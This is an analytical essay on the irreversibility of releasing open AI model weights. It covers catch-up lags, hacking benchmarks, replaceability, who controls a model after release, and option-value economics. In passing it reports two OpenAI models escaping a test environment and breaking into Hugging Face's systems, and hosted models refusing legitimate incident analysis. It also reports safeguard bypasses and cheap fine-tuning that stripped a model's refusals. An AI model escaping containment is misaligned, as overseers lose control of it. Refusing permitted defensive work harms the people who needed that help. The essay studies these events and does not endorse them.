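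MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that in a disarmed world with open borders and good intelligence services, rebuilding the bomb would take so much time and effort that others would notice before anyone succeeded. Others may also notice an attempt to train a new leading model in time, because training takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity. But somebody who kept an old model and a computer able to run it would not need to rebuild anything, so others would not get the same warning.

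## How much a single release changes

A published model can survive for decades and still make little difference if somebody else would have published an equally good one a few months later. The model's permanence affects how long its effects may last, but to judge the decision to publish it, we also need to know what would have happened otherwise.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) multiplies three factors to get the value of what a decision changed. The factors describe a state of affairs that the decision helped bring about, such as everyone having access to a model that can break into computer networks. Significance is the average value the state adds or destroys per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the decision.

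Suppose a capability, once released, stays public for a century, and someone else would have released it four months later. The decision to release it accounts for four of those 1,200 months, so its contingency is 0.33 per cent. Multiplying this by the persistence of a century gives four months again. If the capability stayed public for a thousand years, the contingency would be ten times smaller and the product would still be four months. As long as a substitute is certain to arrive, the product depends only on the length of the lead, not on how long the weights stay public.

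The effect is limited to a four-month lead only if someone else was certain to release the capability. A 1 per cent chance that nobody else would ever have released it adds an expected one year of availability over the century, three times as much as the four-month lead. To show that a release changes little, one therefore has to estimate the usual delay and also rule out, with some confidence, that rivals would have stopped publishing or that governments would have stopped them.

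### How far open models trail closed ones

The catch-up lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. It is the best evidence about the usual delay, and it gives a rough idea of how much sooner the public would get a leading model's abilities if its developer published the weights immediately.

Epoch AI, a research group, measures how far open models lag behind the best closed ones with an index that combines scores from many standard tests. In October 2025 it estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied much more. An open model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

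Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model can pass it with a slightly lower score. If Epoch had required a higher score, the lag would have been six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a lag of about seven months. Whether four or seven months is the better estimate depends largely on whether a slightly weaker model is good enough for the intended use.

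Other tests give results in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put open models about 4.4 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The same page lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of a year earlier or less. People therefore wait only a little longer for a capability they can run at home than for one they can download.

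These figures probably understate the true lag. Closed developers do not always release their best models, so a capability may exist before it appears in the public record. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, plausibly because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's testing institute, compares an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. On a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. Familiarity with the public test need not explain all of the difference between these results, because the tasks also differ. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable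 as a closed model released six months earlier. That spring, it had placed another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

### The lag in hacking skills

An average over all subjects may be misleading for dangerous capabilities, of which researchers have studied hacking most closely. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attacks, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

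AISI also warned that its result did not predict how quickly open models would match the unusually large advances in hacking made by the closed models of April 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similarly strong abilities had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its rival's release as dangerous, but an outside estimate is close to theirs. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research had previously used 291 tasks to estimate that open models lagged by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive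 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

A model can match its closed rivals on one test and fall well behind them on another. Z.ai's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), put GLM-5.3 ahead of two leading American models at finding known weaknesses in software. On a test of turning weaknesses into working attacks, it came behind both. Attackers need both skills, so the first result is weak evidence of how soon they could do without a closed model.

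An average score can also hide whether a model can achieve the most serious outcome. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. K3 moved the public closer to the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, but never reached it. The strongest closed models reached it in 20 cases on average.

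### Is the gap closing?

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this result very seriously and repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them had stayed just under five months throughout.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. The figure was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until another good open model appears, so a figure taken on release day shows the lag at its smallest.

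Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models are close to full marks on a test, they have little room to pull further ahead, so other models seem to catch up even if the leaders are still improving at harder work. A lag of roughly three to eight months is a reasonable summary of 2025 and 2026, but the evidence does not support a confident forecast of whether the next large advance will spread faster or more slowly.

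### The next open model

The catch-up lag applies to a company with a leading closed model that is considering publishing it. But most companies that publish weights are already behind the leaders, and the effect of their release depends on when another open model of the same quality would otherwise appear.

K3 led open-weight models in hacking only briefly. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, and Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 first. If GLM-5.3 would have come out at the same time anyway, K3's release gave the public less than eight weeks of extra access to hacking skills at its level.

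Amazon's Ergo seems to have changed even less. Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, 27 days after those of K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, against K3.1 Pro's 337, so a more capable open model was already available. Ergo may still matter to customers who refuse to use Chinese models, or to engineers who find it easier to adapt. But however long people keep copies of it, it presumably added almost nothing to the general level of dangerous capability in public hands.

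### What four months could cost

Releasing a capability four months early can add serious risk, even though four months is a tiny part of a century. Suppose that the capability's public availability carries a constant 1 per cent chance per year of causing a lasting catastrophe. This rate is assumed for easy arithmetic and has not been measured. The early release then adds a third of a year of exposure, and so about 0.33 percentage points of risk, or one chance in three hundred. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the early release adds about 3,300 expected deaths.

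The figure of 0.33 percentage points is too high if the risk continues for the whole hundred years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63 per cent, so some catastrophes in the extra four months would only take the place of later ones. The early release then raises the total chance by about 0.12 points. If later people end the danger after a few years, the increase stays close to 0.33 points. The early release therefore adds more to the total risk when successors are good at solving the problem, because they would otherwise have been more likely to avoid a catastrophe.

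The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Many capabilities will be most dangerous when they are new and few people have prepared for them. If the yearly risk in that period is 10 per cent, four months of it add almost 3.5 percentage points. Whether an early release adds such months depends on what makes the danger fall. If defenders are already working with closed models, their preparations progress even before the weights are public, and an early release exposes everyone before those preparations are finished. If nobody prepares until the weights are public, an early release mostly makes the dangerous period start earlier without making it longer.

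### "Someone else would do it"

Developers who want to publish can argue that a rival will soon publish something equivalent, so their own restraint would achieve nothing. This replaceability argument has some force, because a follower may need no help from the company it catches up with. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work, and notes that it has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Z.ai would probably have reached GLM-5.3's level even if Moonshot had kept K3 private.

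The argument that someone else would soon release an equivalent model applies to the benefits of a release as much as to the harms. If that model would have come out four months later, the researchers and small businesses who use the current one gain only four months. A developer who disclaims responsibility for lasting misuse on these grounds can't also claim credit for a lasting public good. The argument makes the decision less important but doesn't settle whether to release.

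The substitute may also differ in its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. A careful company's decision to publish before a careless one would help only if users then chose the careful company's model, and anyone planning an attack would choose the other. Publishing a well-protected model first also achieves less when the model is open than when it is hosted, because users can strip the safeguards from any open model.

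A more basic problem is that the lag depends on what developers do. It is short partly because they publish weights and methods, as Moonshot did with Kimi Delta Attention. Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the follower can train on that too. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so even a closed developer shortens the lag by selling access. With the weights, the follower can ask as many questions as its computers allow, and no one can notice the pattern and close its account.

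The four-month lag therefore reflects conditions in which developers keep publishing and selling access. We can't infer from it how long the others would have taken without a particular release, because some of them may have relied on that release. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a follower's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineers. The more a follower relied on the leaders, the less the leaders can excuse a release by saying that the follower would have caught up anyway.

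Nearly simultaneous discoveries by different people raise the same difficulty. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they can produce infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Ten weeks later the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive AI help, that no outside force is needed, as Terence Tao recorded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

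If the two groups worked independently, the short interval suggests that neither was indispensable, but they disagree about whether they did. Live Science reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's proof was less independent than the dates suggest. Hearing that an approach is promising can save a rival a long search, much as Soviet physicists learned from the news of Hiroshima that their own project could succeed. The two theorems are also different, so even if the groups worked completely independently, this would show only that someone else was about to prove something closely related.

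### Small steps and short leads

A developer can be right that its own release changes very little, even when several such releases together change a great deal. Suppose five developers can publish the same dangerous model, one developer per month for the next five months, and nobody else can for ten years. If only the first holds back, the model becomes public a month later. If only one of the others holds back, nothing changes, because the model is already public. If all five hold back, the model doesn't become public for ten years.

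This gives a developer with no influence over the other four little reason to hold back alone, but a strong reason to seek an agreement or accept a law that binds all five. A company that opposes such a law because its own release would change nothing is mistaken, since the law would also apply to its rivals.

The effects of successive releases can also add up. If each of twelve releases helps other developers finish the next one a month sooner, the thirteenth comes out a year earlier than it would have. Someone who examined each release separately would find only a one-month effect and might miss the total.

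Finally, a short lead may be long enough for something irreversible to happen, so the estimated effect of a release depends on whether one measures the model's availability or its consequences. Suppose that a criminal uses a newly published model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. If the model would have been public four months later anyway, the release made it available only four months sooner. But the hospital might have fixed the weakness by then, in which case the deaths, which are permanent, would not have happened without the early release. The benefits can be permanent too, as when a researcher uses the model to find a treatment four months sooner, in time for patients who could not have waited.

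## Which choices successors lose and which they gain

Releasing a model's weights changes who can make decisions about the model, even if the release brings a capability forward by only four months. While the weights are private, the developer makes those decisions, and a government can give the developer orders. After publication, everyone who has a copy makes the decisions for that copy. Some earlier choices disappear, others become harder to carry out, and several pass to different people.

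### What a release takes away

Before a model is released, a government can forbid a capability by telling one company not to offer it. Afterwards, it can still forbid law-abiding companies to use the model, as some American officials were reportedly considering for Chinese models in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in a company statement that such a ban would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Forbidding the capability altogether becomes much harder after release even if it needs a data centre, and practically impossible if it runs on a home computer.

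A developer that hosts its model can also license its users, by checking who they are and turning some away. Once the model is published, whoever runs the computers makes most of this choice. A cloud company can still vet its customers, and the developer keeps some control over large businesses through its terms, as Moonshot does with K3. But outsiders may not know which model a product uses. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the base.

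Governments have also declined to require licenses for published models when they could have tried. *The open weight paradox* recounts that an earlier American export rule exempted published weights. It also exempted models derived from them if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher, so nearly every derivative qualified. Officials judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. A later government that disagrees can write a stricter rule, but it can't recall what developers published in the meantime.

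Nobody can set the pace at which a published model spreads. A developer with private weights can admit a hundred testers, then a thousand companies, and stop if something goes wrong. Once the weights are published, the pace depends on how quickly people find hardware and uses for them. A government could slow this by restricting chips, but that would make chips harder to get for everyone else who needs them. Developers and their governments can still decide how quickly to release later models. In a November report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) mention that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

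Once an outsider has downloaded a powerful model, a later government can no longer prevent others from using it by keeping it in state custody, as states do with plutonium. But any government can then provide the model as a public service more cheaply, because it can run its own copy without buying the developer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in leading models, and that a world dominated by them ends with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. Ball's employer earns its money mainly from closed models and would benefit if policymakers agreed with him. But the House committees describe leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state funds, which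 gives his argument some support.

Nobody can correct a flaw in every copy of a published model, since each holder decides whether to install a repair. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects. A developer who fixed this flaw could not update the products that other companies had built on the old version, and the buyers of those products might not know which models they contained. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in defence of open models, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, so people would at least know that they had something to repair.

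### What a release adds

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Anthropic's hosted models to help investigate, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The staff then ran a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped. Without it, they would have had to persuade a provider to change its rules during the emergency.

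Brookings also argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can scrutinise them. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for this, since the staff used the model and did not study its weights. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Later generations certainly gain permission to inspect the weights, but how much they can learn depends on how well researchers come to understand them. The freedom to modify a model is more immediately useful, including to careless and malicious people. Bot Mutiny relays an estimate that it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

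Holders of published weights can also run a model without asking its maker. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba for it. A small model can run inside a car or a rescue drone, where losing the connection to a distant server could be dangerous. Most users still need a cloud company's permission to run the largest models, but they can choose among several such companies.

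A company may use published weights to compete with their maker, as Anysphere could with Composer 2, subject to the maker's licence. As IANS points out, a downloaded model also stays usable if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. Both advantages apply only to models that have already been released. A competitor that cannot train its own base model still depends on further releases, and a model still needs maintenance after its maker is gone.

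### How use makes a model harder to give up

Hardly anyone depends on a model on the day it is released. A year later, companies may have adapted it to their data, tested it and built products around it, and they would have to repeat this work with a replacement if they gave it up. This dependence makes the release harder to reverse, separately from the difficulty of finding copies.

The report by John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, focuses on this danger. They compare Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight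 AI draws rebuke*, summarises the chairs as warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The committees' evidence suggests that AI models are easier to replace than the older equipment to which they compare them. Their foreword says that removing the older equipment takes years and costs billions, while replacing AI models "can take months of work". The food delivery company DoorDash told them it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

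Many companies can replace their models at the same time, so if each needs six months, the country as a whole need not take years. It could take years if nobody knew where the models were or had anything to replace them with. According to the committees, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site over the previous year, but because nobody has to buy them, spending figures are a poor guide to who uses them. The best American open model stood tenth in the ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo came out eleven days after the report and scored close to Moonshot's best model. It has probably made replacement easier, so finding the models may take longer than replacing them.

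Moolenaar and Garbarino have an interest in making later removal look difficult, because it strengthens their case for acting now. When they opened the inquiry in April, they accused Airbnb and Anysphere of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open-weight models, so their complaint is about whose models Americans depend on. In their letter to DoorDash, they do acknowledge that businesses may choose Chinese models for their capability, cost and flexibility (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

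DoorDash replied that it supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the real economy and not only the largest companies, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). It also signed the open letter that Microsoft published, which more than 270 organisations had joined by early August. The letter presents open weights as protection against dependence on one provider, since customers can hold the weights themselves. Many of the signatories are not neutral, because they sell chips, cloud services or products that run open models. Closed developers also have an interest in the outcome. Lawfare relays an unnamed source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open weights, while Amodei maintains that Anthropic has never advocated one.

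Werdmuller (2026), in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, considers the barriers to switching models superficial, because an engineer can often send the same prompt to a different one. On this view, the contracts and business services around a model are what tie customers down. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, is far more worried about China but sees dependence arising in much the same way, because Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the technology around them. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so they had apparently not become dependent in this way. Such dependence is more likely to develop where a customer also buys Chinese cloud services.

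Adoption also creates political opposition to later restrictions, because a company that saves money with a model will resist rules that take it away. DoorDash was defending open weights in public while the committees were investigating it. Companies come to depend on hosted models too, and may have to rewrite their products at short notice if the provider withdraws one. Nobody can force such a change on all users of an open-weight model at once. This protects users from a provider's arbitrary decisions, but it also means a later government would have to persuade or compel them one by one.

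### Diffusion and lasting control

Many of these changes will matter for only a few years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what could make an influence last much longer. He is responding to the view that, apart from human extinction, the effects of present actions wash out over time. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the value of the future. The more familiar term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave, whereas MacAskill also wants to include rulers who could change course but never will.

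Some mechanisms in the essay give people more control over what comes after them. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of its weights in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely, design the values of new beings, or make their own beliefs unshakeable. Other mechanisms remove the disturbances that have upset such plans before. There may be nothing important left to invent, one power may dominate the world, or defence may become so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone. Control could also grow in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty.

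A published model would rarely meet MacAskill's conditions by itself, because its influence shrinks as newer models replace it and someone else would usually have published a similar one. The spread of a technology is also not one of the listed mechanisms, but it can make them more or less likely to operate. The AI that enforces a constitution, for example, has to stop people from building military or police AI that is disloyal to it, which is harder if thousands of people already hold capable models. In a related argument about the near future, Brookings warns that a handful of closed providers would concentrate too much power.

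But releasing a model's weights does not redistribute computing power. A state with a hundred times as many processors as its opponents can run roughly a hundred times as many copies of the same model. According to Forethought's essay, even a small lead could soon become decisive during very rapid AI progress, so opponents who are always a few months behind may be too late. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its army and security service. Open models would not prevent a government from doing this.

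The spread of AI capabilities may even give rulers a reason to increase their control. MacAskill notes that new discoveries could make biological weapons accessible to many people, and that the surveillance leaders use to secure their power could also reduce this danger. A government that introduces such surveillance because it cannot recall a dangerous model may thereby stay in power for ten years, and it can use that time to secure another twenty.

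Surviving copies of AI models hinder both tyrants and elected assemblies, but they most weaken restrictions that a single capable group can defeat, such as a ban on AI help with designing a pandemic virus. Amodei worries that an attacker could act quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Holding power is easier than enforcing such a ban, because a ruling group can tolerate old models on private computers as long as it controls the army and the data centres. Wide diffusion therefore makes restrictions that need everyone's compliance close to impossible to enforce. It makes lasting control by one group less likely mainly where computing power is also widely held, although keeping models closed carries its own risk of entrenched power.

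The table shows who holds each choice about a model while its weights are private and after they become public.

| Choice | Before release | After release | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding the capability | The developer and its government | Governments, for companies and data centres they can identify | Dearer if it needs a data centre; practically removed if it runs at home |
| Licensing users | The developer | Cloud hosts, and the developer for large businesses | Mostly moved |
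| Setting the pace of spread | The developer and its government | Nobody directly; governments can restrict chips | Removed for this model |
| Keeping the only copies in public custody | The developer's government, if it takes control of them | Nobody | Removed |
| Offering the model as a public service | Governments that reach an agreement with the developer or take control of it | Any government with enough computing power | Spread to more holders |
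| Correcting a flaw in every copy | The developer | Nobody; each holder can repair its own copy | Removed |
| Inspecting and modifying the model | The developer and anyone it admits | Every holder | Spread to more holders |
| Running it without the developer's permission | Nobody else | Holders with the hardware; others through a host | Created |
| Competing with its maker by using the weights | Companies the developer allows | Any holder, within the licence | Spread to more holders |
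| Keeping it after the maker has gone | Nobody else | Every holder who maintains a copy | Created |

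## What waiting is worth

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still decide to release them later, when it may have better information. Two papers from 1974 gave economists a way to value the chance to decide later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers wild land that nobody could restore after building on it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers conclude that planners will take irreversible steps too often if they go by the average of the possible outcomes and ignore the fact that they may soon learn which outcome is the real one. Quasi-option value is the extra value that postponing such a step has because planners may learn something before deciding.

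### Now, later or never

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) reduces the problem to two periods. If we apply this to an AI model, the developer either releases it in the first period (x₁ = 1) or waits (x₁ = 0). Between the two periods, the developer learns whether the model is safe. If it waited, it can choose again in the second period (x₂ = 0 or 1). If it released the model, nobody can take it back, so x₂ must be 1.

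Call the expected value of releasing now V(1). The value of not releasing now depends on what the developer can do with the second period, so Traeger gives it three versions. Vⁿ(0) is the value if the choice is now or never. Vᵖ(0) is the value if the developer can postpone the release but will learn nothing in the meantime. Vˡ(0) is the value if it can postpone and will also learn. The net present value (NPV), the simple option value (SOV) and the quasi-option value (QOV) are differences between these numbers:

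NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

The NPV, the result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, is the gain from acting now rather than never. The SOV is the value of being able to act later without new information, and the QOV is the value that learning adds to that option. A developer that can wait and learn should release now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides gives the equivalent condition NPV > QOV + SOV.

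Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. The model has a 0.8 probability of proving safe, in which case it brings another 40 in the second period. If it proves dangerous, it brings a loss of 100 in that period instead. Not releasing the model has a value of 0. These numbers are invented, and the units could be money or any other measure of welfare.

| Plan | If safe (0.8) | If dangerous (0.2) | Expected value |
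|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 22 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then release without having learned anything | 40 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn, and release only if safe | 40 | 0 | 32 |

The NPV of an immediate release is 22, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the SOV is 12 and the QOV is 32 − 12 = 20. Their sum is 32, which is more than 22, so waiting is better.

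The quasi-option value of 20 is the probability of danger, 0.2, multiplied by the loss of 100 that the developer would avoid. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) derives the same expression for any project that would still look worthwhile in the second period without further information. The benefit of 40 does not affect the calculation because the developer collects it in the second period either way, so a large long-term benefit is no reason to hurry. By waiting, the developer gives up only the 10 from the first period. If the probability of danger were below 0.1, the expected loss avoided would be less than 10, and the developer should release now.

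A quasi-option value is never negative, since one can always ignore what one learns, but it can be too small to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann defended this distinction against another economist, Freeman, who thought that quasi-option value could be negative, having mistaken it for the whole net benefit of preservation, which can be. Arrow and Fisher had already written that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that one then balances them against the costs "in the usual way".

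The freedom to wait is worth 10 in the example, because the developer can get 32 with it and 22 without it. Economists who study investment call this number an option value, while the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, calls it a quasi-option value. Traeger's figure is larger because it measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Estimates from different authors are therefore not always comparable.

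The example also weights both periods equally. If gains and losses in the second period count for only a fraction β of those in the first, waiting is worth 32β and releasing now is worth 10 + 12β, so waiting is better only if β is above one half. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns 4 or nothing with equal probability, and waiting is better only if β is above two thirds.

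### Learning in time

In the example so far, the answer always arrives before the second period, and nobody else releases an equivalent model. Now let q be the probability that the answer arrives in time, and h the probability that someone else releases an equivalent model at the end of the first period. Assume that the two events are independent, and let b be the first-period benefit, which has been 10 so far.

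If someone else releases, the second-period consequences follow whatever the developer has learned, and they are worth 12 on average. If nobody else does, waiting is worth 32 when the answer arrives and 12 when it does not, since the developer would then release anyway. The value of waiting is therefore

12h + (1 − h)[32q + 12(1 − q)] = 12 + 20q(1 − h).

Releasing now is worth b + 12. Waiting is better only if b < 20q(1 − h), so with b = 10, q(1 − h) must exceed 0.5. If the chance of an answer (q) is 70 per cent and the chance of a rival's release (h) is 20 per cent, the product is 0.56 and waiting is slightly better. If h is 30 per cent, the product is 0.49 and waiting is slightly worse. This calculation counts only the lost first-period benefit against waiting, and any lasting harm from waiting would have to be added to b.

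Because open models follow one another within months, h rises quickly with the length of the wait. Suppose that equivalents appear at random, after four months on average, and that the benefit of 10 accrues evenly over the first four months. The chance that none appears during a four-month wait is about 37 per cent, so waiting that long is worse than releasing immediately, even if the answer is certain to arrive. A two-month wait leaves a 61 per cent chance that none appears and gives up only 5 of the benefit, so a 42 per cent chance of getting the answer is enough to justify it. When competitors follow this closely, a developer may do better to prepare a question it can settle quickly than to postpone the release for longer.

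Waits between announcing a model and publishing it have varied widely. Commey (2026) records in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, while the wait for Kimi K3 was eleven days. The length of a wait is a poor measure of its worth unless one also knows what somebody was trying to find out.

The assumption that q and h are independent may fail in either direction. If the developer publishes a warning, some rivals may heed it and hold back, so h should count only those who would ignore it. But a rival may also treat the developer's hesitation as an opportunity to release. Waiting helps only if the model is dangerous, so the relevant probability is that, given a dangerous model, the warning arrives and nobody releases an equivalent anyway.

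The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action can also be worthwhile if the action improves in the meantime. Suppose defenders could halve the possible loss to 50, but only if the weights stayed private during the first period. Waiting without learning anything would then be worth 32 − 10 = 22, as much as releasing now.

Commey has a formula for whether the defenders would finish in time. If they complete their work at an average rate of μ per year and capable adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of λ, the probability that the defences come first during a wait of τ years is

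μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year wait succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and even an endless wait would hardly do better. An announced preparation period may therefore offer very little protection if the people preparing are slow.

What researchers learn about safety can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses in AI development at different times and allows for research findings to lose value as models become more capable. In one version, they keep half their value after each unit of progress. Safety research may also be more productive with stronger models, so researchers can learn more during a later pause than an earlier one, although waiting exposes people to the earlier dangers. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results carry over fully,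 it is best to do the research first.

### Learning without releasing

Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when the information arrives without the irreversible step, and dependent when the step itself produces it. Independent learning need not be free or automatic. Finding out whether a forest contains medicinal plants takes biological research, but it doesn't require cutting down the forest. By contrast, a company probably has to drill some exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that their conclusions about quasi-option value do not carry over to dependent learning, which strengthens the case for taking at least part of the step.

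They expected independent learning to be more common in environmental decisions, because the main uncertainty is usually about what would be lost. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses the example of a wild relative of maize found in a remote part of Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several virus diseases, so breeders might be able to use it if its habitat is preserved. In a partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, and the immediate advantage of development would have to exceed that amount to justify going ahead.

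Both kinds of learning matter for AI models. Before anyone publishes a model, testers can measure how well it attacks a computer network, as the British and American institutes did with K3. They can also remove its safeguards and see what it will do without them. It is much harder to learn in advance what new uses thousands of strangers will invent for the model, or whether attackers or defenders will adopt it faster.

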